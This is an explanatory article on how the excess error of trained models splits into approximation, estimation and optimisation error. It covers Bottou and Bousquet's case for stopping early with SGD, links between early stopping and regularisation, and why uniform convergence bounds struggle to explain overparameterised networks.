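# Optimisation error and statistical error in training large learning systems

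## What are approximation, estimation and optimisation error?

Training a machine learning model means using examples to set its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Almost every trained model makes some errors on new cases, and statistical learning theory divides the avoidable part of those errors by cause. Approximation error is the part that would remain even with the best possible parameters. Estimation error, which many authors call statistical error, arises because the number of examples is finite, and the parameters that best fit them are rarely the best for all cases. Optimisation error comes from ending training before the computer has found the parameters that best fit the examples.

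*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) traces the split into approximation and estimation error to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added optimisation error, because finding the exact best setting for a large set of examples often takes too much computing time.

### Terms used in training

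A loss function measures how far a model's output is from the correct answer. For numerical outputs, this is usually the squared difference. A model family is the set of all functions that one design can produce as its parameters vary. For example, the straight lines y = a + bx form a family with two parameters. A neural network is a function that combines many simple units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of its inputs, adding a constant and passing the result through a fixed function. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, so all networks with the same layout form one model family.

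Training also needs an objective, the quantity to minimise, which is usually the average loss on the examples. Gradient descent works out which small change of the parameters would lower the objective fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. Each step requires a calculation for every example, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from one random example or a small batch, so each step takes less computation but its direction is noisy. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples.

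How close these methods get to the lowest point depends on the shape of the objective. A convex objective is bowl-shaped, so a descent with suitable steps cannot get stuck in a hollow above the lowest point. A non-convex objective may have many such hollows, as well as saddle points, where the surface is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. The objective of a neural network is typically non-convex, and Petersen and Zech point out that training is then generally not guaranteed to reach the lowest point.

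A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large, general body of text (pretraining), then on smaller, more selective data (fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an action or a whole reply and receives a score rather than a correct answer to imitate. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

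### The excess risk as a sum

Suppose that inputs x and correct outputs y come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. The population risk R(f) of a model f is its average loss over that whole distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly without knowing the distribution. What a developer can compute is the empirical risk $R_n(f)$, the average loss on the n training examples. Four models then matter, in the notation of Bottou and Bousquet:

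- $f^*$ is the best possible predictor, with the lowest population risk of any function whatever.
- $f^*_F$ is the best in the family F, with the lowest population risk among the models that the chosen design can produce.
- $f_n$ is the exact empirical minimiser, with the lowest empirical risk in the family.
- $\tilde f_n$ is the model that training actually returns. Its empirical risk may exceed that of $f_n$ by up to a tolerance ρ.

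Even $f^*$ has some risk when the outputs are noisy, and no amount of training removes it. The excess risk of the returned model is whatever comes on top:

$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f^*_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

In the sum, the risks of $f^*_F$ and $f_n$ are each added once and subtracted once, so the equation holds exactly for any loss function. Bottou and Bousquet average every term over the random draw of the training examples. The approximation error cannot be negative, because $f^*$ has the lowest risk of all functions. The estimation error cannot be negative either, because $f_n$ belongs to the family in which $f^*_F$ has the lowest risk, but neither argument applies to the optimisation error.

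Brown and Ali show that, for squared loss and a wide class of related losses, the bias contains the approximation error and part of the estimation error, while the variance contains the optimisation error and the rest of the estimation error. Bias and variance are therefore not the same as approximation and estimation error.

A developer can change the size of the family, the number of examples and the tolerance. Bottou and Bousquet list the typical effects:

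| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model family | falls | rises | no fixed direction | rises |
| More training examples | no change | falls | no fixed direction | rises |
| Larger tolerance | no change | no change | rises | falls |

When computing time is limited, an hour used to reach a tighter tolerance is not available for processing more examples or training a larger model. The least secure claim for modern networks is that estimation error rises with model size. It rests on upper bounds, and Petersen and Zech stress that such bounds do not prove that a network with more parameters than examples must predict badly.

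### A worked example with fifty points

The numbers in this example are invented. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each output is the value of an unknown curve $f^*$ plus random noise of variance 1. A developer fits a polynomial of degree 4 or less to 50 such points, using squared loss.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, uses the same kind of problem as a running example. In this problem, the excess risk of a model equals the average squared distance between the model and $f^*$. That distance is easy to compute if we write every polynomial as a weighted sum of standard shapes, one for each degree (a constant, a sloping line, a parabola and so on). If the shapes are the rescaled Legendre polynomials, the average squared distance between two curves is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. We also assume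 that the 50 inputs are spread evenly enough for the same rule to hold on the sample.

Training starts with all weights at zero and is set up so that the weights of the smoother shapes change fastest. The developer stops training before it converges.

| | $f^*$ | $f^*_F$ | $f_n$ | $\tilde f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, degree 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weight, degree 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
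| Weight, degree 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weight, degree 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weight, degree 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Weight, degree 5 | 0.20 | none | none | none |
| Population risk | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Empirical risk | – | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The true curve has a degree-5 component that the family cannot express. The best model in the family matches every other component, so the approximation error is 0.20² = 0.04.

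The exact minimiser $f_n$ differs from each of the five true weights because it fits the noise in the 50 points as well as the curve. It is off by 0.10 on each of the first three weights and by 0.20 on each of the last two. The squares of these differences add up to an estimation error of 0.11.

The returned model $\tilde f_n$ misses three weights by 0.10 each and has the other two right, so its squared errors sum to 0.03. The sum for the exact minimiser is 0.11, so the optimisation error is 0.03 − 0.11 = −0.08. Adding the approximation error of 0.04 and the estimation error of 0.11 gives a total excess risk of 0.04 + 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.07, which matches the difference between the population risks in the table, 1.07 − 1.00.

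In the same example, the best family size depends on the sample size. In problems of this kind, the average estimation error is the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by the number of points. Here that is 5/50 = 0.10, close to the 0.11 in this sample. Adding the degree-5 shape would remove 0.04 of approximation error and add about 1/50 = 0.02 of estimation error, so the larger family would be better for an exact minimiser. With only 20 points, the extra weight would add about 1/20 = 0.05 of estimation error, which is more than the 0.04 removed, so the smaller family would be better.

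### Two definitions of optimisation error

The literature defines optimisation error in two ways. Bottou and Bousquet define it as a gap in population risk, $R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)$, and Brown and Ali follow them. Jiao and colleagues define it as a gap in empirical risk, $R_n(\tilde f_n) - R_n(f_n)$, and Bach (2024), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, likewise uses the name for the permitted excess in empirical risk. The most important difference, which Rosenberg (2018) points out in lecture slides for a New York University course, is that only the population gap can be negative. The empirical gap is at least zero because $f_n$ has the lowest empirical risk of any model in the family.

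In the polynomial example, the empirical gap is 0.99 − 0.93 = +0.06, while the population gap is −0.08. If the developer had finished training, the weights of degrees 3 and 4 would have moved to 0.20 and −0.20, although their true values are zero, and the weight of degree 2 would have moved from its true value of 0.30 to 0.40. These changes would have fitted noise, lowering the loss on the 50 training points by 0.06 but raising the loss on new points by 0.08. A negative optimisation error therefore means that stopping early produced a model that predicts better than the finished one.

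Stopping early does not always help. At the start of training, with every weight at zero, the empirical gap is 1.41 and the population gap is +1.23. A developer who stopped there would lose nearly all the benefit of the data.

The two definitions also belong in different formulas. Putting the empirical gap of 0.06 into the telescoping sum gives 0.21, whereas the actual excess risk is 0.07. Jiao and colleagues instead use the empirical gap in an inequality that bounds the excess risk by the sum of the approximation error, the empirical gap, and twice the largest difference between population and empirical risk anywhere in the family. The difference for $f_n$ alone is 1.15 − 0.93 = 0.22, so the bound in the example is at least 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.44 = 0.54. Such a bound can guarantee that the error stays below some level, but it is a poor guide to which source of error dominates in a given model.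 The exact sum is better for that, and it is clearest to call the population gap the optimisation error and the empirical gap the tolerance.

Even the exact sum is harder to apply to large neural networks. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that $f_n$ is unique. Brown and Ali note that if it is not, two exact minimisers have the same empirical risk but may have different population risks, so the optimisation error depends on which one is used for comparison. Rosenberg observes that nobody knows how to find an exact minimiser for neural networks. Bach warns that the optimisation error may not shrink to zero and that an analysis has to include it. He also shows that one can bound the population risk directly, without reference to $f_n$, for single-pass SGD on models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss.

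Bottou and Bousquet's analysis implies that developers should stop optimising once the optimisation error is no larger than the estimation error. They derived this advice for convex objectives and models that are linear in their parameters. Large neural networks are not linear in their parameters, and their training objectives are not convex. With the difficulties above, this makes it unclear whether developers can use the advice to decide when to stop training such networks.

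All three errors are differences in average loss, but a developer who wants a system to behave safely may care about behaviour that the loss measures badly or not at all. When the training objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants, the difference between the two is a specification gap, which none of the three errors includes. This leaves open whether splitting the error into three still helps when the aim is safe behaviour rather than accurate prediction.

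## Why did the classical theory advise stopping early?

In the early 2000s, many machine learning researchers favoured models with convex objectives, such as the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of examples with as wide a margin as possible. Few of them knew how well SGD could do on such models, as Léon Bottou recalled in an interview with Facebook (2018) after his 2007 paper with Olivier Bousquet won a test-of-time award. He added that available data was then growing much faster than computing power.

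Bottou and Bousquet observed that the empirical risk only approximates the population risk, so there is little reason to minimise it to many decimal places. They devote most of their paper to working out how much precision is worth the computing time.

### The budget problem

A developer has at most $n_{\max}$ examples and at most $T_{\max}$ of computing time. Bottou and Bousquet treat training as a choice of three things within these limits, namely the model family F, the tolerance ρ and the number n of examples to use:

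$$\min_{F,\,\rho,\,n}\ \big(\text{approximation} + \text{estimation} + \text{optimisation error}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad n \le n_{\max},\ \ T(F,\rho,n) \le T_{\max}$$

Here T(F, ρ, n) is the time the chosen algorithm needs to reach tolerance ρ on n examples. The number of examples is a choice because a developer can discard data to finish in time.

A small-scale problem is limited by the number of examples rather than by computing time. The developer should then use all the examples and make ρ so small that the optimisation error no longer matters, which leaves only the size of the family to choose.

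The classical theory advised stopping early for large-scale problems, where computing time runs out before the examples do. Setting the optimisation tolerance above zero leaves time to train on more examples, which can lower the population risk.

The names are slightly misleading, since the distinction depends on which resource is scarce, not on the size of the dataset. Fitting a small linear model to a million examples on a fast machine is a small-scale problem in this sense. The same problem can change from one kind to the other when a developer buys more computers or collects more data.

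### Deriving the bound

To find a good tolerance, Bottou and Bousquet bound the estimation and optimisation errors together. They keep the family fixed, which removes the approximation error from the problem, and they assume that its models are linear in d parameters. They also assume that the inputs, outputs and parameters are bounded and that the loss changes at a limited rate. A standard result, called uniform convergence, then applies:

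$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{f \in F}\,|R(f) - R_n(f)| \;\le\; c\sqrt{d/n}$$

The largest gap between population and empirical risk in the family is on average at most $c\sqrt{d/n}$, where $c$ is a positive constant whose value may change from one formula to the next.

The excess risk of the returned model $\tilde f_n$ over the best model in the family is a sum of four differences:

$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*_F) = \big[R(\tilde f_n) - R_n(\tilde f_n)\big] + \big[R_n(\tilde f_n) - R_n(f_n)\big] + \big[R_n(f_n) - R_n(f^*_F)\big] + \big[R_n(f^*_F) - R(f^*_F)\big]$$

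The outer two brackets compare the two kinds of risk for a single model, so uniform convergence bounds each of them by $c\sqrt{d/n}$. The second bracket is at most ρ by the definition of the tolerance. The third is at most zero, because no model in the family has a lower empirical risk than $f_n$. Adding these up gives

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{optimisation error} \;\le\; c\left(\rho + \sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

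Suppose that a model with d = 1,000 parameters is trained on n = 10 million examples, so that √(d/n) is 0.01, and that c = 1. A tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02, a tolerance of 0.001 gives 0.011, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ gives 0.01000001. The first tenfold reduction in tolerance lowers the bound by 0.009, and all the later reductions together lower it by less than 0.001.

### Faster rates

Bottou and Bousquet note that √(d/n) is too pessimistic in many important cases. A more general bound on the total excess error is

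$$c\left(\text{approximation error} + \left(\frac{d}{n}\log\frac{n}{d}\right)^{\alpha} + \rho\right),\qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The exponent α depends on how noisy the comparison between two models is. Suppose a model's average loss is almost as low as that of the best model in the family. If the two models also have almost the same loss on nearly every example, a modest sample is enough to tell which is better, and α is close to 1. If their losses differ widely on individual examples, the comparison needs far more data, and α can be as low as 1/2.

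The two main ways to establish a high α are to use a strictly convex loss, such as squared loss, and to assume something about the data, for example that few inputs lie near the boundary where two classes are equally likely.

With the same d and n as before, and α = 1, the statistical term is 0.0001 × log(10,000), or about 0.0009. This is roughly a tenth of the earlier 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 would be too loose and one near 0.001 would be reasonable. A developer therefore needs to know α as well as d and n to choose a tolerance from the bound, and α is rarely known.

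### The cost of precision in four algorithms

How much time a tighter tolerance takes depends on the algorithm. Bottou and Bousquet compare four:

- Gradient descent (GD) uses all n examples in each step.
- Second-order gradient descent (2GD) also corrects each step for the curvature of the objective, so that it moves further in flat directions. Bottou and Bousquet assume that the curvature at the minimum is known in advance, which is more favourable than any practical method.
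- SGD uses one random example per step and shrinks its steps in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far.
- Second-order SGD (2SGD) adds the same curvature correction to SGD.

The table below gives their results up to constant factors. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the minimum, and is large when the objective is shaped like a long, narrow valley. The number ν measures how noisy the gradients of single examples are, relative to the curvature. The last column gives the time needed to reduce the statistical term and the tolerance to a target ε.

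| Algorithm | Time per step | Steps to tolerance ρ | Time to tolerance ρ | Time to error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | $nd$ | $\kappa\log\frac1\rho$ | $nd\kappa\log\frac1\rho$ | $\frac{d^2\kappa}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}}\log^2\frac1\varepsilon$ |
| 2GD | $d^2+nd$ | $\log\log\frac1\rho$ | $(d^2+nd)\log\log\frac1\rho$ | $\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}}\log\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\log\frac1\varepsilon$ |
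| SGD | $d$ | $\frac{\nu\kappa^2}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d\nu\kappa^2}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d\nu\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}$ |
| 2SGD | $d^2$ | $\frac{\nu}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2\nu}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2\nu}{\varepsilon}$ |

SGD is a very poor optimiser. Tightening ρ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ multiplies the number of SGD steps by a million. The same change multiplies the number of GD steps by only 4, because log(10⁸) is four times log(10²), and roughly doubles the number of 2GD steps.

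The ranking changes in the last column. To reach a total error of ε, the tolerance has to be about ε, and the number of examples has to be about $d\,\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Substituting these into the time for GD gives the entry in the table. The time for SGD does not depend on n, so the extra examples do not slow it down. Halving ε doubles the time for SGD, whatever α is. For GD, it takes a little more than twice as long when α = 1, and more than four times as long when α = 1/2.

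One GD step on ten million examples takes as much computation as ten million SGD steps. Early in training, most examples would move the parameters in roughly the same direction, so averaging over all of them adds little. The noise in SGD becomes a serious obstacle only near the minimum of the empirical risk, where the remaining differences in empirical risk are smaller than the statistical error. Reducing the empirical risk further then does little to lower the population risk.

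SGD has another advantage when every example is new, because each step then follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. For strongly convex objectives (those that curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere), the review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a rate of 1/k for the excess population risk after k such steps. This guarantee holds only until SGD has used every training example once. According to the same review, methods that use the full training set eventually overtake SGD on training error if they run for enough epochs.

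The constants can still matter more than the rates. When α = 1, the GD entry divided by the SGD entry is $d\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/(\nu\kappa)$, so GD has the better bound when the valley is narrow enough (large κ). Bottou and Bousquet call d, κ and ν very important in practice. In the 2018 interview, however, Bottou said SGD was "working even better than predicted by our framework", because of helpful effects the analysis had left out.

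### Why the two terms should be of the same order

Bottou explains in *Large-Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2010) that the total error falls only as fast as its slowest term, so effort that makes another term fall faster is wasted. Suppose, for example, that d = 1,000 and α = 1, and drop the logarithm so that the statistical term is d/n. If the developer wants d/n + ρ to equal 0.01, a looser tolerance ρ requires more examples, and a tighter one requires more steps.

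| Tolerance ρ | Examples needed | GD: single-example gradients (× κ) | SGD: steps (× νκ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 1,000,000 | 4.7 million | 111 |
| 0.005 | 200,000 | 1.06 million | 200 |
| 0.0013 | 115,000 | 0.76 million | 769 |
| 0.00001 | 100,100 | 1.15 million | 100,000 |

GD needs the least computation at a tolerance of about 0.0013, around a seventh of the statistical term, so "the same order" means within a modest factor rather than exactly equal. Too much precision also adds little computation for GD, since the last row needs only about 50% more than the best one.

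Reducing the optimisation error from 0.005 to 0.00001 multiplies the number of SGD steps by 500, while the target error stays the same. The advice to stop early is therefore far more relevant to SGD than to the precise solvers of the time, and developers train neural networks with SGD and its variants.

### The text-classification experiments

In a longer version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet tested the theory on RCV1, a collection of news documents, where the task was to recognise documents of one category. They swapped the official training and test sets to get more training data, leaving 781,265 documents for training and 23,149 for testing. They described each document by 47,152 numbers based on how often words occur in it.

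Bottou and Bousquet trained linear models with the hinge loss, which is standard for SVMs, and with the logistic loss, a smooth alternative. Both objectives included a penalty of strength λ on large parameters. The other solvers in the comparison were SVMLight and SVMPerf, both standard for SVMs, and TRON, a fast second-order method.

| Loss | Algorithm | Training time | Training objective | Test error |
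|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, λ = 10⁻⁴ | SVMLight | 23,642 s | 0.2275 | 6.02% |
| Hinge, λ = 10⁻⁴ | SVMPerf | 66 s | 0.2278 | 6.03% |
| Hinge, λ = 10⁻⁴ | SGD | 1.4 s | 0.2275 | 6.02% |
| Logistic, λ = 10⁻⁵ | TRON, ρ = 10⁻² | 30 s | 0.18907 | 5.68% |
| Logistic, λ = 10⁻⁵ | TRON, ρ = 10⁻³ | 44 s | 0.18890 | 5.70% |
| Logistic, λ = 10⁻⁵ | SGD | 2.3 s | 0.18893 | 5.66% |

SGD reached the same test error as SVMLight in 1.4 seconds instead of six and a half hours. The more precise of the two TRON runs took another 14 seconds and lowered the training objective slightly, but its test error was 0.02 percentage points higher, a difference of about five documents, which is too few to mean anything. Changing the loss and penalty made a difference of about 80 documents, much more than any choice of algorithm.

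Bottou and Bousquet also plotted training time against tolerance. TRON reached the minimum to ten digits in less than a minute, and SGD could not reach that precision. But the test loss had stopped improving at a much looser tolerance than the one at which TRON overtook SGD.

Another experiment tested discarding data. With a budget of one second, a batch method called conjugate gradients did much better when trained on 30,000 random documents than on the full training set. SGD on the full set reached the same test loss much faster. It also avoided having to guess the right subset size, for which Bottou and Bousquet had no method.

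These results support the ranking of the algorithms, but they do not make the bound a usable stopping rule. For RCV1, √(d/n) is about 0.25. If c were 1, the rule would allow training to stop at a logistic objective of about 0.44, more than twice its minimum of 0.19. The value of c is unknown, and a developer still has to watch the loss on separate examples to see when it stops falling.

The paper's last experiment used a conditional random field, which labels all the words of a sentence together, to divide sentences into phrases. A standard batch solver took 4,335 seconds and SGD took 568. SGD's final training objective was 0.6% higher, but the accuracy scores on test sentences were 93.74% for the batch solver and 93.75% for SGD. The model had 1,679,700 parameters and only 106,978 training phrases. This ratio d/n is so large that the bound guarantees nothing, but as on RCV1, the extra optimisation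 did not improve test accuracy.

A single pass over the data is sometimes enough. Bottou states that, under suitable conditions and with a large enough training set, one pass of second-order SGD approaches the best model in the family as efficiently as the exact empirical minimiser does. A variant that averages the parameters over all steps needs less computation and, in theory, has the same property. On a task with 100,000 examples and 500 variables, this variant came close to the best test loss after one pass. On the phrase-division task it did not reach its theoretical performance, and Bottou warns that reaching it can take a very long time.

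### When further training does harm

So far, the reason to stop has been that further optimisation wastes computing time. But further optimisation can also raise the population risk, as it did in the polynomial example, and then even a developer with unlimited computing time should stop.

The bound c(ρ + √(d/n)) does not capture this harm, because a smaller ρ always makes the bound smaller. The harm is most likely in small-scale problems, where Bottou and Bousquet recommend the smallest possible tolerance. For these problems, they expect the developer to prevent overfitting by choosing a smaller family or adding a penalty on large parameters. Early stopping can also prevent overfitting when the family is too large and there is no penalty. Statisticians call any such restraint regularisation.

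The mechanism is easiest to see in least squares. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting with all parameters at zero. The inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and $s_i$ is their mean squared size along direction i. By time t, training has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-ts_i}$ of the distance from zero to the exact least-squares solution in that direction. Training is 99% complete at about t = 4.6 where $s_i$ = 1, and at about t = 460 where $s_i$ = 0.01.

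If new inputs are distributed like the training inputs, the formulas of Ali and colleagues give the average excess population risk as

$$\sum_i\left(s_i b_i^2\,e^{-2ts_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-e^{-ts_i}\right)^2\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the true coefficient along direction i and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. The first part is the signal that training has not yet learned, and it shrinks over time. The second part is the noise that training has fitted, and it grows until it reaches σ²/n in every direction. Continuing to train in a direction pays off only while the signal still to be gained there is larger than the noise that comes with it.

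In an invented example, the noise σ²/n is 0.01. One strong direction has $s$ = 1 and a signal $sb^2$ of 1. Twenty weak directions each have $s$ = 0.01 and a signal of 0.001, which is less than the noise.

| Training time t | Signal not yet learned | Noise fitted | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.020 | 0 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.004 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
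| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

By t = 10, the model has fitted the strong direction and has barely changed in the weak ones. Continuing to the end makes the excess risk more than seven times as large, because almost everything left to fit is noise.

Early stopping helps when the directions the model learns slowly contain mostly noise, but it raises the excess risk when they contain important signal. If each weak direction had a signal of 0.1 instead of 0.001, for example, stopping at t = 10 would leave an excess risk of about 1.65, compared with 0.21 for finished training.

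A penalty on large parameters has almost the same effect as stopping early. In ridge regression, the developer adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the objective and minimises it exactly. This shrinks the solution along each direction to a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of its unpenalised value, so it also suppresses the weak directions most. Ali and colleagues prove that stopping at time t gives a risk in estimating the coefficients that is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. When both methods have their best settings, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22, on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction. A developer can therefore avoid the harm of long training by adding a penalty and training to the end. The RCV1 objectives contained such a penalty, which may be why their test loss levelled off instead of rising.

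Similar results hold for kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarity functions, one for each training example. These models can often fit their training data exactly, although their least-squares objective is still convex. In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto compare two training paths that start from the same point. One follows the gradient of the empirical risk, and the other that of the population risk. The population path leads to the true function, while the empirical path usually ends at an overfitted one. The two paths are close early on, so following the empirical path brings the model nearer to the true function. Later they separate, and the best time to stop balances the population path's remaining distance to the true function against the gap between the two paths.

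With a constant step size, their rule stops after about $m^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps, where m is the number of examples and r measures how smooth the true function is. For r = 1/2, this means 10 steps with a thousand examples and 100 with a million. More data thus justifies longer training, just as it justifies a tighter tolerance in Bottou and Bousquet's analysis. However, a developer does not usually know r.

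Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, give a rule for when to stop training that a developer can compute from the training data, without separate validation examples. The rule uses an estimate of the noise variance and the spread of the inputs along each direction. In a simulation with 100 noisy points on a V-shaped curve, the prediction error fell until about step 20 and then rose. They also compared their rule with the common practice of holding out half the data to decide when to stop, running 10,000 trials for each sample size. Their rule gave lower errors for samples larger than 50. It assumes that the true function belongs to a known class, and they acknowledge that holding out data may be more robust when this assumption is wrong.

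### The assumptions behind the advice

Bottou and Bousquet's argument about wasted computing time relies on several assumptions, most of which they state openly:

- The objective is convex and has a single minimum, with some curvature in every direction there. Otherwise the step counts in the table may not hold, and a developer cannot tell how far the empirical risk is above its lowest value. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* argues that the convex results can still describe SGD near a local minimum, but the tolerance then refers to that minimum only.
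- The family is fixed and linear in its parameters. Bottou and Bousquet leave out the approximation error because they did not think they could treat it meaningfully without discussing how to select features. In practice, a developer can also use the saved computing time to train a larger model, which is a central consideration in compute-optimal training.
- There are many more examples than parameters. When d is as large as n, √(d/n) is at least 1, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is then of no use. This is the usual situation for networks that can fit their training data exactly.
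- Uniform convergence gives a realistic picture of the errors. The bound covers the worst model in the family, including models that training would never return, and the analysis treats upper bounds as if they were the errors themselves. If the real estimation error is much smaller than its bound, a tolerance chosen from the bound stops training too soon.
- The training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. If that distribution changes, more examples from the old one do not reduce the estimation error in the way that the formula predicts.
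- The training loss is the loss that the developer cares about. Even the RCV1 experiments departed from this slightly, since training minimised the hinge or logistic loss while the goal was to classify documents correctly. The two agreed well enough there for the advice to work, but a larger specification gap would undermine it.

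## Does the advice hold for networks that can fit their training data exactly?

An overparameterised network violates several of these assumptions. It has more parameters than training examples, its objective is not convex, and many different parameter settings reach the lowest possible training loss. Some of the classical advice still holds, such as stopping early when labels are noisy. But a developer cannot calculate when to stop from the numbers of parameters and examples, and some networks keep improving long after they have fitted every example.

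### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then repeated the training on a copy in which every label was random. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three networks trained without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters.

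| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Random labels contain nothing to learn, so test accuracy drops to 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with unchanged settings and only a modest increase in training time. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

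The usual uniform bounds depend on the model family, the number of examples and sometimes the inputs, but not on the labels. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test error is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that covers both cases must be at least 90 points, so it guarantees almost nothing about the network with true labels. Bottou and Bousquet's bound doesn't help either, because √(d/n) is about 5.7. If c were 1, the developer could meet a tolerance of that size without any training.

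*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random-label results to argue against the idea that training might use only a small, simple part of the family, to which a tighter bound would apply. If that part were simple, training and test error would have to be close. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would also be high, but it is almost zero.

Explicit regularisation does not explain the good results on true labels either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with a penalty on large parameters and random cropping of the images, only about three percentage points more than without them.

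The lack of convexity has caused less trouble than the classical theory suggests. Jiao and colleagues describe one reason, which applies to suitably initialised networks so wide that training barely changes how they process their inputs. Under further assumptions about the data, such networks satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

$$\|\nabla R_n(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; 2c\,\big(R_n(\theta) - \min R_n\big)$$

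θ stands for the parameters and c is a positive constant. The inequality means that the gradient cannot be zero above the lowest training loss, which rules out local minima and saddle points there. With a suitable step size, the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss then shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, add that networks often predict well even where the conditions of such proofs fail.

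### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to apply uniform convergence only to the models that gradient descent reaches on real data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that this narrower approach can fail too.

They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of images of handwritten digits. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With m examples, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$. Two published bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values with more examples. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the test error by about 63%, while the bounds became almost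 five times as large. These runs used one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also construct problems in which uniform convergence provably fails, even when it is applied only to the classifiers that gradient descent returns. These classifiers all have a test error of at most a small ε, but uniform convergence over them still gives a bound of at least 1 − ε.

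In their linear example, part of each input indicates the class and many other coordinates contain noise. The trained classifier is right on almost every new input, but its weights keep a trace of the noise in its training set S. Reversing the sign of that noise gives a dataset S′ that is as likely as S, and the classifier gets every example in S′ wrong. By symmetry, the classifier trained on S′ gets every example in S wrong. So the set of trained classifiers contains one with an empirical error of 1 on S and a population error near zero. A uniform convergence bound must be at least as large as this gap, even though gradient descent would never return that classifier when trained on S.

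The result does not rule out useful uniform bounds for training with an explicit penalty on the weights, but without such a penalty, a developer cannot rely on a uniform bound to set a tolerance.

### Many exact minimisers

As Brown and Ali noted, exact minimisers can differ in population risk. The estimation error then depends on which of them training finds.

An invented example with one training point shows how large the difference can be. A developer fits y = ax₁ + bx₂ to the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, y = 2. The true rule is y = x₁, so the best parameters are a = 1 and b = 0. Every pair (a, b) with 2a + b = 2 fits the point exactly. If the two inputs are independent, with mean zero and mean square 1, the population risk is (a − 1)² + b².

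| a | b | Empirical risk | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

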